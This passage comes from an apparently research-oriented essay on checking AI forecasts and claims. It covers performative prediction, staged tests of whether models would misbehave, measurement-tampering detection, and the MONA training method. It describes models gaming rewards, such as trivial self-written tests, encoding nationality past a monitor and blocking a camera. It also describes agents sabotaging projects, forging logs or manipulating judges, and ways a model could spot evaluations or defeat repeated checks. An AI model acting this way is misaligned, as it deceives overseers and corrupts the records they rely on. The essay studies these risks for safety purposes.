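Hudson proves that when each predictor does the best it can given the others' reports, people get the action they most prefer, and all the reports about that action are honest. So competition avoids the impossibility result for a single forecaster. Hudson also proves that no scoring rule that is symmetric across predictors, actions and outcomes can achieve this unless it makes the predictors compete in this way, so developers can't expect the right incentives to arise by accident.

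The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Unequal knowledge can restore the incentive to mislead. Suppose plan A's true chance of success is 0.55 and plan B's is 0.6. Both predictors know B's chance, but one mistakenly puts A's at 0.1. If the better-informed predictor is honest, people choose B and the two predictors tie. If it reports 0.61 for A, people choose A, the slightly worse plan. Its small exaggeration is penalized much less than its rival's mistake, so it wins by about 0.2.

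Competition also gives predictors only a weak incentive to be honest about actions that nobody takes, since they lose nothing by honesty but usually gain nothing either. Hudson shows that people can strengthen this incentive by choosing among actions at random. Unlike with a single forecaster, they can limit the random choice to actions they would be willing to take if they knew the truth, so they never have to risk a catastrophe. But they still can't score a report that an action would be catastrophic, which is the kind of report they most need from a guardrail.

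One version strictly rewards honesty about everything. People would take an action the predictors disagree about whenever there was one, and otherwise take the action with the best forecast. If the predictors had perfect knowledge, they would never disagree, and people would always take the best action. But even slight errors would make the predictors disagree constantly, and people would then choose actions for no good reason.

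Hudson tested the basic idea in a small artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly initialised neural network determined the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker mostly chose the actions that looked best. Hudson let the predictors learn from their influence on these choices. Without competition, the predictors became very accurate about the actions taken, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With competition, both accuracy and results kept improving. Competition could also undo manipulation that a predictor had already learned, and it worked faster when the competing predictions differed than when they were identical.

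In one version of the experiment, the competing predictions came from the same model with different parts of its network randomly switched off, so they disagreed somewhat. This didn't lead to dishonesty, which is encouraging given how much the proof assumes, but Hudson says the method still needs testing in more complex environments and on real data. Two copies of a capable model could share a blind spot, and competition between them wouldn't reveal it. They can't both improve their scores by colluding, but they might still agree on a lie if they cared about something else.

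Competition between predictors is most useful for the least ambitious version of the hopeful argument, which requires people to make good decisions but not to settle every question. If the predictors are well informed and optimize only for their scores, people can choose well between plans without finding out what would have happened under the plan they rejected.

### Whether a model would misbehave if it could

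Some of the most important counterfactual claims are about the model itself. Suppose someone claims that a model would copy itself to an outside server if it could get away with it. Good behaviour while developers are watching closely doesn't settle the claim, because the model would behave well either way. Developers can ask the model, but Blandfort and Pawar found almost no correlation between models' predictions about their own behaviour and how they actually behaved.

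Developers can also stage the opportunity. They might leave what looks like an administrator's password in a file and give the model access to a server that appears to be unmonitored. If the model treats the situation as real, developers have created the condition in the claim without the danger, and can observe what the model does instead of guessing what it would have done.

If a model recognises that it is being tested, testers learn only how it behaves in tests. It may behave well because it is safe or because it detected that people were watching. If it misbehaves, testers at least learn that it can, but it may have treated the test as a game in which nobody would get hurt.

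Bengio and colleagues list the ability to detect evaluations among recent warning signs. They cite 2025 work by Abdelnabi and Salem on models that adjust their behaviour when they detect a test, and a 2026 paper by Fornasiere and colleagues on the possibility that models can also detect training. So developers can no longer assume that a model treats a staged opportunity as real.

Staged tests don't need to fool a model every time to catch it misbehaving. If a model that would misbehave recognises 90% of staged opportunities, and each test is independent, its chance of getting through 50 tests uncaught is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But the tests may share a giveaway, such as passwords that are always suspiciously easy to find. A model that has noticed this giveaway could recognise all 50 tests, and another thousand built the same way would add no information.

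Even misbehaviour can be hard to interpret. Suppose that in a fully simulated setting, a model sometimes attacks computers outside its assigned task without being asked. That would be good evidence that it could carry out such attacks and that the limits of its task didn't reliably stop it. What it would do to real targets would depend partly on whether it believed the simulated ones were real. That belief is a latent variable, so developers would need the model to report it honestly in order to interpret a test of whether they could trust the model.

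Developers could make tests more realistic by replaying records of real work with a single detail changed, or by giving the model real opportunities to do minor harm. For example, a company might leave a small sum in an account that its model could empty. The company would learn something if the model took the money, but a model that left it alone might be either honest or waiting for a better opportunity.

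A bigger opportunity is harder to fake. A staged chance to steal a password needs one convincing server, while a staged chance to take control of a country's power grid would need convincing engineers, news reports and responses from other systems. A more capable model could check more of these for mistakes. Developers could avoid the imitation by giving the model real control of the grid, but then they would be taking the risk that the test was meant to measure.

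In 2020 Christiano noted that randomised experiments can provide evidence about what someone would do, but that he couldn't check a counterfactual claim about conditions he couldn't create in an experiment. For the same reason, people can't check a claim about what a model would do with an opportunity that nobody can safely give it or convincingly fake, however long they wait.

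## Predictions that change what they predict

Suppose a government asks a model how likely a petrol shortage is next week, and publishes the answer. Drivers who read that a shortage is likely fill their tanks early, which makes one more likely. The model controls no pumps or pipelines, but it can help bring about the observation that vindicates it just by answering. This contradicts premise 4 of the hopeful argument, which is that a model can't bring about that observation.

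A prediction is performative if announcing it changes the probability of the predicted event. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the name to the philosophy of language, where a "performative utterance" does something, as a promise does. A forecast that nobody reads changes nothing, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) is too broad in claiming that performative predictions occur whenever a model's prediction concerns people. But knowledge is safety-relevant only if learning it would change a decision, so forecasts that matter for safety are especially likely to be performative.

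### Accurate forecasts as fixed points

Let *p* be the probability that the model reports, and let *f*(*p*) be the event's probability once people have read the report. The report is accurate if *p* = *f*(*p*), and mathematicians call such a value a fixed point of *f*. For the petrol shortage, suppose that

*f*(*p*) = 0.3 + 0.5*p*.

If the government announces that there is no chance of a shortage, the chance is 30%. If it announces that a shortage is certain, the chance is 80%. If the chance rises linearly between these two points, the only accurate announcement is 60%, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

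Sometimes no possible forecast is accurate. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, imagine officials who impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large Covid-19 outbreak is above one half. In this example, distancing always prevents an outbreak and one always happens without it, so a forecast above one half makes an outbreak impossible and any other forecast makes it certain. If developers score the model with the Brier loss, its best forecast is exactly 0.5, the highest at which officials do nothing.

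The example depends on a sudden threshold. If *f* changes smoothly, its graph starts at or above the line where report and truth are equal and ends at or below it, so it must meet the line somewhere. Heitzig (2026) recounts in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that economists proved the general result in 1954, in reply to claims that public predictions of social events were impossible. Real officials probably respond less abruptly than those in the example, so an accurate forecast will often exist.

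Several different forecasts may also each be accurate once published. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of a bank run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate. A model that announced 90% in many such cases would have a flawless record, although most of the banks would have been saved if it had announced 10%, which would have been equally accurate.

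### Why a false forecast can score best

For the petrol shortage, honesty requires a report of 0.6. The expected Brier loss is the same as for an ordinary forecast, except that the true probability now depends on the report:

*f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*)) + (*p* − *f*(*p*))².

The first term measures how uncertain the event is, and the second measures how wrong the report is. With *f*(*p*) = 0.3 + 0.5*p*, the total simplifies to 0.3 − 0.1*p*, so a higher report always lowers the expected loss.

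| Report | True probability after the report | Expected Brier loss | Expected log score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Infinite |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.218 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Infinite |

The model minimizes its Brier loss by reporting that a shortage is certain. This report is false, which adds 0.04 to the loss, but it also makes the shortage less uncertain, which subtracts 0.08. The log score never rewards false certainty, because the penalty for being wrong would be infinite. But it still rewards exaggeration, since the best report is about 0.82 when the true probability is 0.71.

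Waiting to see what happens doesn't help here. By the end of the week everyone knows whether the pumps ran dry, and the developers record the outcome correctly, but they still give the model a better average score for a false forecast that caused extra shortages.

People could catch this exaggeration by checking calibration, because when the model announced that a shortage was certain, one would follow only 80% of the time. But if drivers learned to read "100%" as "80%", they would react differently, and *f* would change. When the model picks the worst of several accurate reports, checking calibration can't reveal its influence.

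The problem is worse in the bank example, where reports of 10% and 90% have the same expected Brier loss, 0.09. The score therefore gives an honest model no reason to prefer the 10% report, which makes a run much less likely. If the model's report doesn't have to match the resulting probability of a run, its best report is 100%, which makes a run about 95% likely and lowers the expected loss to 0.054.

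### How large the distortion can be

Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the forecaster knows how its report will affect the event and maximizes its expected score. They show that no strictly proper scoring rule guarantees an accurate report, even if people's reactions dampen the forecast's influence and leave only one accurate report. If *f* is smooth and drawn at random from a sufficiently varied collection, there is zero probability that a report strictly between 0 and 1 is accurate and also maximizes the expected score.

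In the petrol example, if the model reports 0.7 instead of 0.6, the true probability rises to 0.65. Being wrong by 0.05 adds 0.0025 to the expected loss, but the fall in uncertainty subtracts 0.0125. As an exaggeration gets smaller, the loss it adds shrinks with its square, while the loss it removes shrinks only in proportion to it, so some exaggeration nearly always lowers the expected loss. The exceptions are forecasts that could change slightly without affecting the event's probability, and events for which the accurate forecast is exactly 50%.

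The distortion is limited if people react weakly to the prediction. For a yes-or-no event and the Brier loss, the bound proved by Oesterheld and colleagues implies that the best report is wrong by at most half the largest slope of *f*. The error is therefore at most 25 percentage points if the largest slope is 0.5, and at most 5 if it is 0.1. It may be much smaller than the bound. For example, if the petrol forecast had a slope of 0.1 and the accurate report were still 0.6, the best report would be about 0.61.

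A tiny incentive can produce a large distortion. Suppose the slope is 0.5 and the accurate report is 0.51. The best report is again 1, which is about 25 points too high, but its expected loss is only 0.005 lower than that of the accurate report. A difference that small might never affect what a model learns from noisy outcomes.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen linear reactions. In 948 completed runs, the average distance between the best-scoring report and the true probabilities was 0.10. Because the reactions were invented, this figure is weak evidence of how far off real forecasts would be.

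If there are only two possible outcomes and a limit on the slope is known, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. But any such rule must penalize some errors far more than others. Paying a human forecaster this way might involve millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for the same accuracy near one half. An AI model trained with such a rule might become much less accurate at probabilities where errors barely affect its score. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. When the prediction's influence is small, the error that people must tolerate grows at least in proportion to that influence.

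### Changing what the score rewards

Developers could also punish misreporting directly. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds an audit that is more likely to expose a forecaster the further the report is from the truth. With suitable numbers, one of the models in that paper is exactly the petrol example. If *q* sets how likely the audit is to catch a given misreport and *c* is the fine, the forecaster's best report is

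0.6 + 0.1/(*qc*),

or 1 if that is smaller. When *qc* is 1 the best report is 0.7, and when *qc* is 10 it is 0.61. Larger fines bring it closer to 0.6, but no finite fine makes honesty exactly optimal.

Chan's alternative is to pay the forecaster a fixed amount whatever happens, so that only the fine from an audit affects the total reward. The forecaster then does best by reporting honestly. But the auditor must know how far a report is from the truth, and Chan acknowledges that a false forecast may look as plausible as an accurate one. People who could reliably tell them apart would have little need for the model. Chan also leaves open how to impose the fine on an algorithm. Developers could subtract it from a model's reward during training, but they would still need to know when to do so.

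Boeken and colleagues would instead have the model estimate how likely an outbreak is if officials impose distancing and how likely it is if they don't. Both estimates can be correct, because announcing them affects the outbreak only by affecting what officials do. In general, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist if people specify everything through which the announcement could influence the event. If they know only which things can cause which others, specifying less doesn't guarantee that a correct forecast exists. A petrol forecast that specified how many drivers would fill up early might still fail if the announcement also led suppliers to send extra tankers.

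But having a correct forecast doesn't give the model a reason to report it. The model can still score better by steering people towards whatever is easiest to predict, as in the earlier choice between plans A and B. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't remove this incentive in general, because people may respond to a correct forecast in a way that makes the outcome harder to predict, which lowers the model's score. Hudson avoids the problem by making predictors compete.

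One remedy from Boeken and colleagues adds a bonus for accuracy to the earlier idea of rewarding good outcomes. If the bonus is always smaller than the difference between the benefits of any two actions, the forecaster can't gain by steering people to a worse action. But to set the bonus, people must know a minimum size for that difference.

Their other remedy is to penalize the model only for being wrong, not for the uncertainty of the event. In the petrol example, the penalty is then just (*p* − *f*(*p*))², which is zero for the honest report and 0.04 for a report of 1. This is difficult to apply because people observe only whether there was a shortage, never *f*(*p*) itself.

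They can estimate the cost without bias if the same announcement leads to at least two independent outcomes. Suppose *n* similar weeks follow the same report *p*, and shortages occur in a share *s* of them. The score is

(*s* − *p*)² − *s*(1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1).

For two weeks and a report of 1, this score is 1 if neither week has a shortage and 0 otherwise. The chance of no shortage in either week is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the expected score is 0.04, which is exactly the loss from the false report. For an honest report of 0.6, the expected score is 0.

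This works well for events that recur under similar conditions, as petrol shortages might. It doesn't help with a unique event, such as a particular country attacking its neighbour this year. The score also treats accurate forecasts alike, so it wouldn't make the model prefer a 10% chance of a bank run to a 90% chance.

### When training would teach a model to do this

The forecaster described so far knows how people will react and tries to get the best score. A trained model may do neither. Turtel and colleagues trained on events that had already happened. Such training can't reward a model for influencing events, because its forecasts can't change the outcomes.

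Training a model on outcomes that its predictions affect need not reward it for steering those outcomes. Suppose the model reports a probability of 1 that a shortage will occur, and developers then train it towards what happened, as if its report had made no difference. Shortages occur 80% of the time after that report, so its next report is 0.8. That report lowers the true probability to 0.7, and further rounds bring the report to 0.7, 0.65, 0.625 and eventually 0.6, where it matches the probability it produces. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that several forms of training like this lead to accurate reports under suitable conditions. If there are several accurate reports, the one the model ends up with may depend on where it started, but training doesn't select the one with the best score.

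Reinforcement learning is more worrying if each report affects its own outcome. The model might report 0.6 in some weeks and 1 in others, and developers would find that reports of 1 had the lower average loss. Because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever got the best reward, it would then teach the model to exaggerate, even if nobody, including the model, understood why exaggerating worked.

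*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) uses strictly proper scoring rules directly as rewards for language models, with a method that compares a group of attempts at the same question. If all the attempts are scored against one outcome, none of them can gain by changing that outcome. The same reward could have a different effect if developers published each attempt to a different group of people and scored it on what that group did.

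The early evidence comes from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive hidden if it exists but a model doesn't learn to act on it, and they built small tests to find out which training methods would reveal such incentives. In one test, a model predicts two random numbers, each averaging zero, so zero is the best prediction for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable at the next step. A model can therefore make its later task easier by making a worse prediction now.

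Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a model to reduce its current error, almost never led to this behaviour. Population-based training, which trains many models at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best, often did. Models that had made their own future easier scored better, so their behaviour spread. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made the behaviour more common.

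Competition between models wasn't always necessary. In another test, an agent played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its current reward but raised its next one, and the researchers had set the learning algorithm to count only the current reward. In three of five runs, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, still settled on cooperating 80–90% of the time. Designing a system to ignore future rewards therefore doesn't guarantee that it will.

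Krueger and colleagues trained models to predict which articles people would click in a simulated news service. Seeing an article increased a reader's interest in the topic, and readers who disliked what they saw used the service less. Population-based training produced accurate predictions faster than ordinary training, but it also changed readers' interests more. This extra change appeared only in models with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that a model has to predict fairly well before it can exploit its influence.

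The researchers tried moving models between separate copies of the environment, so that if one model made its surroundings easier to predict, another would get the benefit. This greatly reduced the problem in the small tests but didn't work well in the news simulation. All the models were tiny, and the researchers had deliberately given them opportunities to influence their data. The experiments show that changing the training method can reveal an incentive without any change in the score, but they don't show how often this happens in practice.

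There seems to be no published experiment in which language models learned from announced forecasts that people then acted on. In the nearest result, Blandfort and Pawar saw behaviour change in their self-prediction training, but the retraining caused the change, rather than anyone reading a forecast. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) describes a related loop in which language models influence the prompts and responses used to train their successors.

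Hudson warns that a model trained only on the past might start steering people once deployed, and the warning applies here too. For instance, the model might have learned to search through possible predictions for the one with the highest expected score. No proof about scoring rules can settle whether it would then use its influence, because that depends on how its training generalizes.

### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

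*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a forecaster that is a highly intelligent AI and would manipulate people to get more reward. The paper's counterfactual oracle design removes the reward for manipulation. Occasionally, at random, an automated system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule. In all other cases, the oracle receives no reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer.

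The oracle gets no reward for an answer that people read, so it does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as two parallel worlds, with the reward coming only from the one in which nobody reads the answer. The oracle therefore has no incentive to influence the real world.

The drawback is that the answer assumes nobody will see it, which is false whenever people use it. Suppose petrol shortages occur in 40% of weeks when the government publishes no forecast. The oracle learns to report 0.4, which is correct when the forecast stays hidden. But once the government publishes 0.4, the chance of a shortage rises to 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5.

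Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same gap when they trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became 60% of the forecast plus 70% of what the profit would otherwise have been. The network's error fell to zero when forecasts were hidden, but not when people read them. For a company that would have made 6 without a forecast, a hidden forecast of 6 is correct, but publishing it raises the profit to 7.8. A published forecast would have to be 10.5 to be accurate.

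For warnings, this can be an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent what they predict. A report that an outbreak is certain if nobody reads the report gives people a good reason to act, even though their response makes the outbreak less likely. But the report doesn't show whether distancing would work.

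Hiding answers can also be dangerous. If the oracle predicts an explosion at a chemical plant and the system hides the answer, nobody receives the warning. People can't ask another oracle the same question, because the first might then predict what would happen after people read the second answer. They must also carry out whatever the question is about. For example, a forecast of whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors test the treatment when the answer is hidden. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes hiding answers only in the model the system uses for planning. This avoids losing real warnings, but the prediction then depends on whether that model is right about what would happen without the answers.

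Heitzig's more fundamental objection is that people who have read an answer don't want to know what would have happened if they hadn't read it. Bengio and colleagues would instead train a predictor on statements about what follows when someone sets its published answer to a particular value. They suggest including small artificial cases in which a prediction affects the outcome, so the predictor can learn how this influence works. In the petrol example, the predictor would estimate *f*(*p*) for each possible announcement, and separate software would choose which one to publish. That software might follow a rule that people had written in advance, such as choosing the accurate forecast with the least expected harm, which is 10% in the bank example.

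Heitzig would remove even that choice by publishing a range. The range runs from the probability with no forecast to the accurate forecast reached by repeated correction, provided that higher forecasts never make the event less likely and people react to a range no more extremely than to some single value within it. For petrol, the probability with no forecast is 0.4. Publishing 0.4 would make the true probability 0.5, publishing 0.5 would make it 0.55, and so on towards 0.6, so the published answer would be "between 40% and 60%". This is less precise, but the model can't choose among accurate answers.

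Both proposals need a good estimate of how people would react to announcements that nobody makes. Heitzig lists this as an open problem, because we can observe an outcome only for the published answer. If the government publishes 0.6 every week, it will learn that 0.6 is accurate, but it won't find out whether publishing 0.2 would have been accurate too and led to far fewer shortages.

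## Outcomes, records and judges that a model can influence

A forecaster that only publishes answers can affect events only through the people who read them. Many AI models can also run code, send messages or manage projects. This gives them more direct ways to violate premise 4. Suppose an AI agent manages a company's move to a new payroll system, and developers score its forecasts of how the move will go. The agent could improve its score by influencing what happens, the record of what happened, or the people who later judge the outcome.

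| What the agent influences | Example | Is the settled claim true? | What people find if they look again |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event | It predicts that the move will fail, and neglects it | Yes | The same failure |
| The record | It predicts success, the move fails, and it edits the log | No | Perhaps unpaid staff |
| The judge | It predicts that managers will be satisfied, and lowers their standards | Yes, as worded | Satisfied managers |

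### Making a forecast come true

Suppose the move has a 70% chance of success if the agent does its best. An agent that forecasts 0.7 and does its best has an expected Brier loss of 0.21. An agent that forecasts 0 and then skips a vital step has a loss of almost 0. Its forecast was true, and a calibration check over a hundred such projects would show no problem. Failure is usually easier to arrange than success, since almost anyone can make a project miss its deadline.

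A racketeer who tells a shopkeeper that someone will break her windows unless she pays him is forecasting accurately. His record is no evidence that he is safe, because his forecasts are accurate only because he is dangerous. Likewise, a prediction that the payroll move will fail may be true, but people most need to know why it will fail, and the prediction's score doesn't depend on the reason.

Comparing the agent's projects with other projects is more useful than looking at the failed project more closely, which only confirms the forecast. If the company assigns some projects at random to other agents or to people, and those succeed 70% of the time, this agent's perfect record of predicting failure looks suspicious. But the comparison works only while somebody else still runs projects, and it may not help if the other agents are copies of the same model, because they might all neglect their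 projects.

Waiting for an outcome can make the problem worse. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) prove in *MONA* that an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to control every later state and reward in its task, in the sense that it could score better by controlling them directly. So if developers reward an agent's actions according to how its forecast turns out in a year, it has a year in which influencing the outcome could increase its reward. The agent may never learn to act on this incentive, as Krueger and colleagues found with some training methods. Developers can also prevent this by scoring only forecasters that take no part in the project being forecast, as long as the agent running the project has no incentive to influence the forecaster's score.

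### Changing the record

If the agent edits the log instead, the company records a false claim as true, but people can find the mismatch between the log and what really happened. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) draws this distinction formally. An anomaly that replaces only a reading leaves the real quantity and everything it causes unchanged, while one that changes the process producing the quantity can also change the later effects. For example, if a payroll log falsely shows that the company paid everyone, the unpaid staff are still short of money at the end of the month. But if the agent really did sabotage the project, all the evidence of failure is genuine.

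In July 2026, OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, seemed mainly to be trying to find out how an automated scorer worked, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). This shows that AI agents can target the scoring process, but not that they would falsify a record years later or that training on delayed outcomes would make them try.

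Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) studied whether a model's own knowledge could expose a falsified record. For *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, they built four datasets in which each case has several measurements. In the trusted part of each dataset, the measurements are always right. In the untrusted part, they are sometimes all positive although the outcome was bad, and the researchers called these cases fake positives. They trained language models to predict the measurements, then tried to turn these models into detectors that could tell fake positives from real ones, without ever training the detectors on the true answer to an untrusted case.

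| Dataset | Measurements | Example of a fake positive | Training examples | Share of fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness and description of an object in a computer program | A hard rock replaces the diamond, and altered code fakes the other two readings | 25,000 in each of eight versions | 8% |
| Generated stories | An auditor's three checks on a company's profit | An AI forges the bank's website and records | 3,825 | 13% |
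| Text properties | Three features of a rewritten text | An unrelated instruction adds similar features | 5,313 | 2% |
| Function correctness | Results of 5 to 10 tests of a program | A faulty program passes every test | 113,560 | About 4.5% |

One of the better methods used cases where the measurements disagreed. If one measurement indicates a diamond and another doesn't, someone may have tried to fake the result and only partly succeeded. Roger and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise these cases from the model's internal activations, then applied it to cases where all the measurements agreed. It did better than any other method on the stories and clearly beat simple methods on the text dataset, but on both it fell well short of a classifier trained with the true answers.

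For function correctness, no method significantly improved on the simplest ones, and the models also predicted the test results poorly. The paper is inconsistent about the diamond dataset, reporting in one passage that no method came close to the classifier trained with the true answers and in another that four did.

The researchers had written the tampering into fixed datasets, so no AI system was trying to get past the detector. The text and function datasets also lacked strong evidence of failed tampering, which may partly explain the weaker results. A model that tampered only when it was sure to succeed would leave no failed attempts to learn from.

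Later work has made some progress. *ACE and Diverse Generalization* (2025) describes training several classifiers to agree where the truth and a misleading signal match, but to disagree confidently in some cases where the two may differ, so that one classifier may track the truth. Its developers, who are seeking a patent, report strong performance on the tampering benchmark and call this an early positive sign. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) instead estimates whether an output depends on the same internal mechanisms as a set of trusted outputs. This could expose tampering, but a good new kind of plan might also rely on unfamiliar mechanisms.

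*Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, an online summary, offers the guess that measurement tampering is the most important and tractable kind of latent-knowledge problem. A reader objected in a comment that people can't build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks they want AI to do. They can for payroll, because banks, employees and tax offices keep separate records, but it would be much harder for a thirty-year plan to improve a country's schools.

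### Changing the judge

People who look back on an outcome with accurate records may still judge it unreliably, because the model has changed what they want. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer whose only aim is to fill the world with paperclips. Five years later, a woman who watched it decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes her time to making them. A model that predicted she would be content with this outcome would have been right. She would also now agree with a prediction that watching the advertisement would be good for her, although the idea would have appalled her before she saw it.

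An honest reporter might not help her, because it only has to answer questions about things people already understand, and nobody understands how this advertisement affects its viewers. She could review all five years of her thinking without finding a moment when anything went wrong.

If an advertisement persuades someone to devote her life to paperclips, Christiano and colleagues propose comparing her with other possible versions of herself. Before watching, she didn't much care which of many advertisements she saw. In almost all the futures where she saw a different one, she thinks a life devoted to paperclips is a bad outcome. They would therefore have people in one possible future judge another, so that manipulating the people in a future can't improve its rating. Nobody has to understand how the manipulation works or know that it happened.

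But an unusual opinion isn't always the result of manipulation. In another of their examples, most possible changes to the air would slowly drive people mad without anyone noticing. The mad majority would then outvote the few people who breathed normal air. A woman who changed her mind because she read the one book that explained her mistake could be outvoted in the same way. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge these difficulties and present the proposal only as their best guess.

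The proposal also gives up much of the appeal of eventual observation, because it replaces the observation that was supposed to settle the matter with a counterfactual claim. The people in the other futures never exist, so their verdicts are the model's predictions of what they would say.

Christiano and colleagues suggest a chain of delegation so that no one has to judge a distant and unfamiliar world. A person chooses the possible version of herself tomorrow that she most trusts, that version chooses one for the following day, and so on. Small errors could add up, but Christiano and colleagues reply that people already rely on a similar chain when their daily choices shape who they become. That reply is fair for ordinary errors, which may partly cancel out, but a manipulative AI could push in the same direction every day.

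### Approval before and after the outcome

People can also judge an action before its consequences can change them. This foresight approval rates the action by how useful it looks in advance, while hindsight approval rates it after people have seen its results. Hindsight made a chatbot more honest in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, but finding out whether a television has 8K resolution doesn't change what the customer wants from it. If an action also changes the judge, hindsight approval can reward the action for that change.

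Farquhar and colleagues tested foresight approval in a training method called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize its reward now plus the rewards it expects later. MONA trains it to maximize

*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ,

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward for the current action and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much that action will help in future. The agent can still carry out long plans if the overseer sees the point of each step. But training doesn't reward a step merely because it makes later cheating easier.

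In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then a program, which the researchers scored using those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its reward rose, but its programs did badly on better tests that it hadn't seen. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs.

In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected each one using only the rewritten text. The researchers had designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized mentions of nationality, but ordinary training taught the model to convey it through tone, which the monitor rarely penalized. The model described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for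 a Welsh one. When the researchers changed the nationalities but kept the correct decisions the same, the model's performance fell sharply, which confirmed that it was using nationality. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without nationality, and changing the nationalities didn't affect its performance.

The last experiment used a simple grid where an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole, while with MONA it pushed in one box.

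MONA prevented the cheating in all three experiments without anyone having to detect it. But in the loan task, the researchers also tried basing the approval on outcomes. They had a separate model, which stayed fixed during training, make a decision from the rewritten application and used the result as the approval. The model in training soon learned to signal nationality again, because doing so improved the other model's decisions.

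This is a problem for training agents on eventual outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues contrast their method with Liang and colleagues' use of hindsight, and expect foresight combined with better oversight to be safer for future systems with superhuman abilities. Their experiments offer some support, but two of them had only two steps and the third used a toy grid.

Foresight also has drawbacks. An overseer can still miss cheating within a single step, such as a program that contains a list of the answers its tests expect. An agent that gets approval only for plans people understand also won't learn good plans that are beyond their understanding. For example, one of the best moves the Go program AlphaGo made against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, partly because of this limit on what an agent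 can learn.

Developers can still train a predictor on outcomes, then reward an agent according to how people judge the predicted results of its actions before it takes them. The SmartVault already divides the work in much this way. But the agent must not be able to influence the records the predictor learns from.

### Whether a deception can survive every later look

An optimist can reply that a deception has to survive every later check, since a single success exposes it. A forged payroll log has to agree with this month's bank statements, next year's audit and the memory of every employee. Suppose each check has only a 10% chance of exposing the forgery. If the checks are independent, the chance that 44 of them all miss it is 0.9⁴⁴, or just under 1%, so people would catch it just over 99% of the time.

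The International Olympic Committee, for example, stores athletes' samples for up to ten years and retests them as methods improve. More than a hundred athletes who had passed their tests at the 2008 and 2012 Games failed when their samples were retested.

But repeating checks doesn't make detection more likely if the same weakness defeats all of them. If all 44 auditors read the same forged log, and there is a 10% chance that it contains a mistake they would all notice, the chance of detecting the forgery stays at 10%.

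The inspections don't have to be fully independent. *PerMIT* (2026), a paper on protecting AI agents' stored memory from malicious content, requires only that each new inspection have at least some fixed chance of catching a fault that all the earlier ones missed. If that minimum is 10%, 44 inspections still catch at least 99% of faults.

A good enough forgery can violate even this condition. Suppose half of all forgeries are crude and the other half defeat every check. Each check has a 20% chance of catching a crude one, so the first check has a 10% chance of catching a forgery. But if ten checks have found nothing, the forgery is probably one of the good ones, and the eleventh check has only about a 2% chance of catching it. All 44 checks together catch only about half of the forgeries.

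People also have to believe the check that succeeds. If each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 44 checks of an honest log will produce at least one false alarm 36% of the time. People who know this may dismiss a correct alarm unless it comes with evidence they can confirm.

The optimist's reply works much better for records than for events or judges. If the agent really did let the payroll move fail, 44 accurate checks will all confirm the failure. If the agent has lowered the managers' standards, they can examine all the evidence and still approve.

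### Keeping checks beyond a model's reach

Checks that are independent today may not stay that way. A model might have no access to an archive when it makes a claim, but be running the archive ten years later.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a study of AI controllers for mobile phone networks, gives an exact limit for one kind of monitoring. If an attacker can falsify *q* of the measurements and they are otherwise free of noise, the monitor can guarantee safety only if the measurements left after removing any 2*q* of them would still determine everything relevant to safety.

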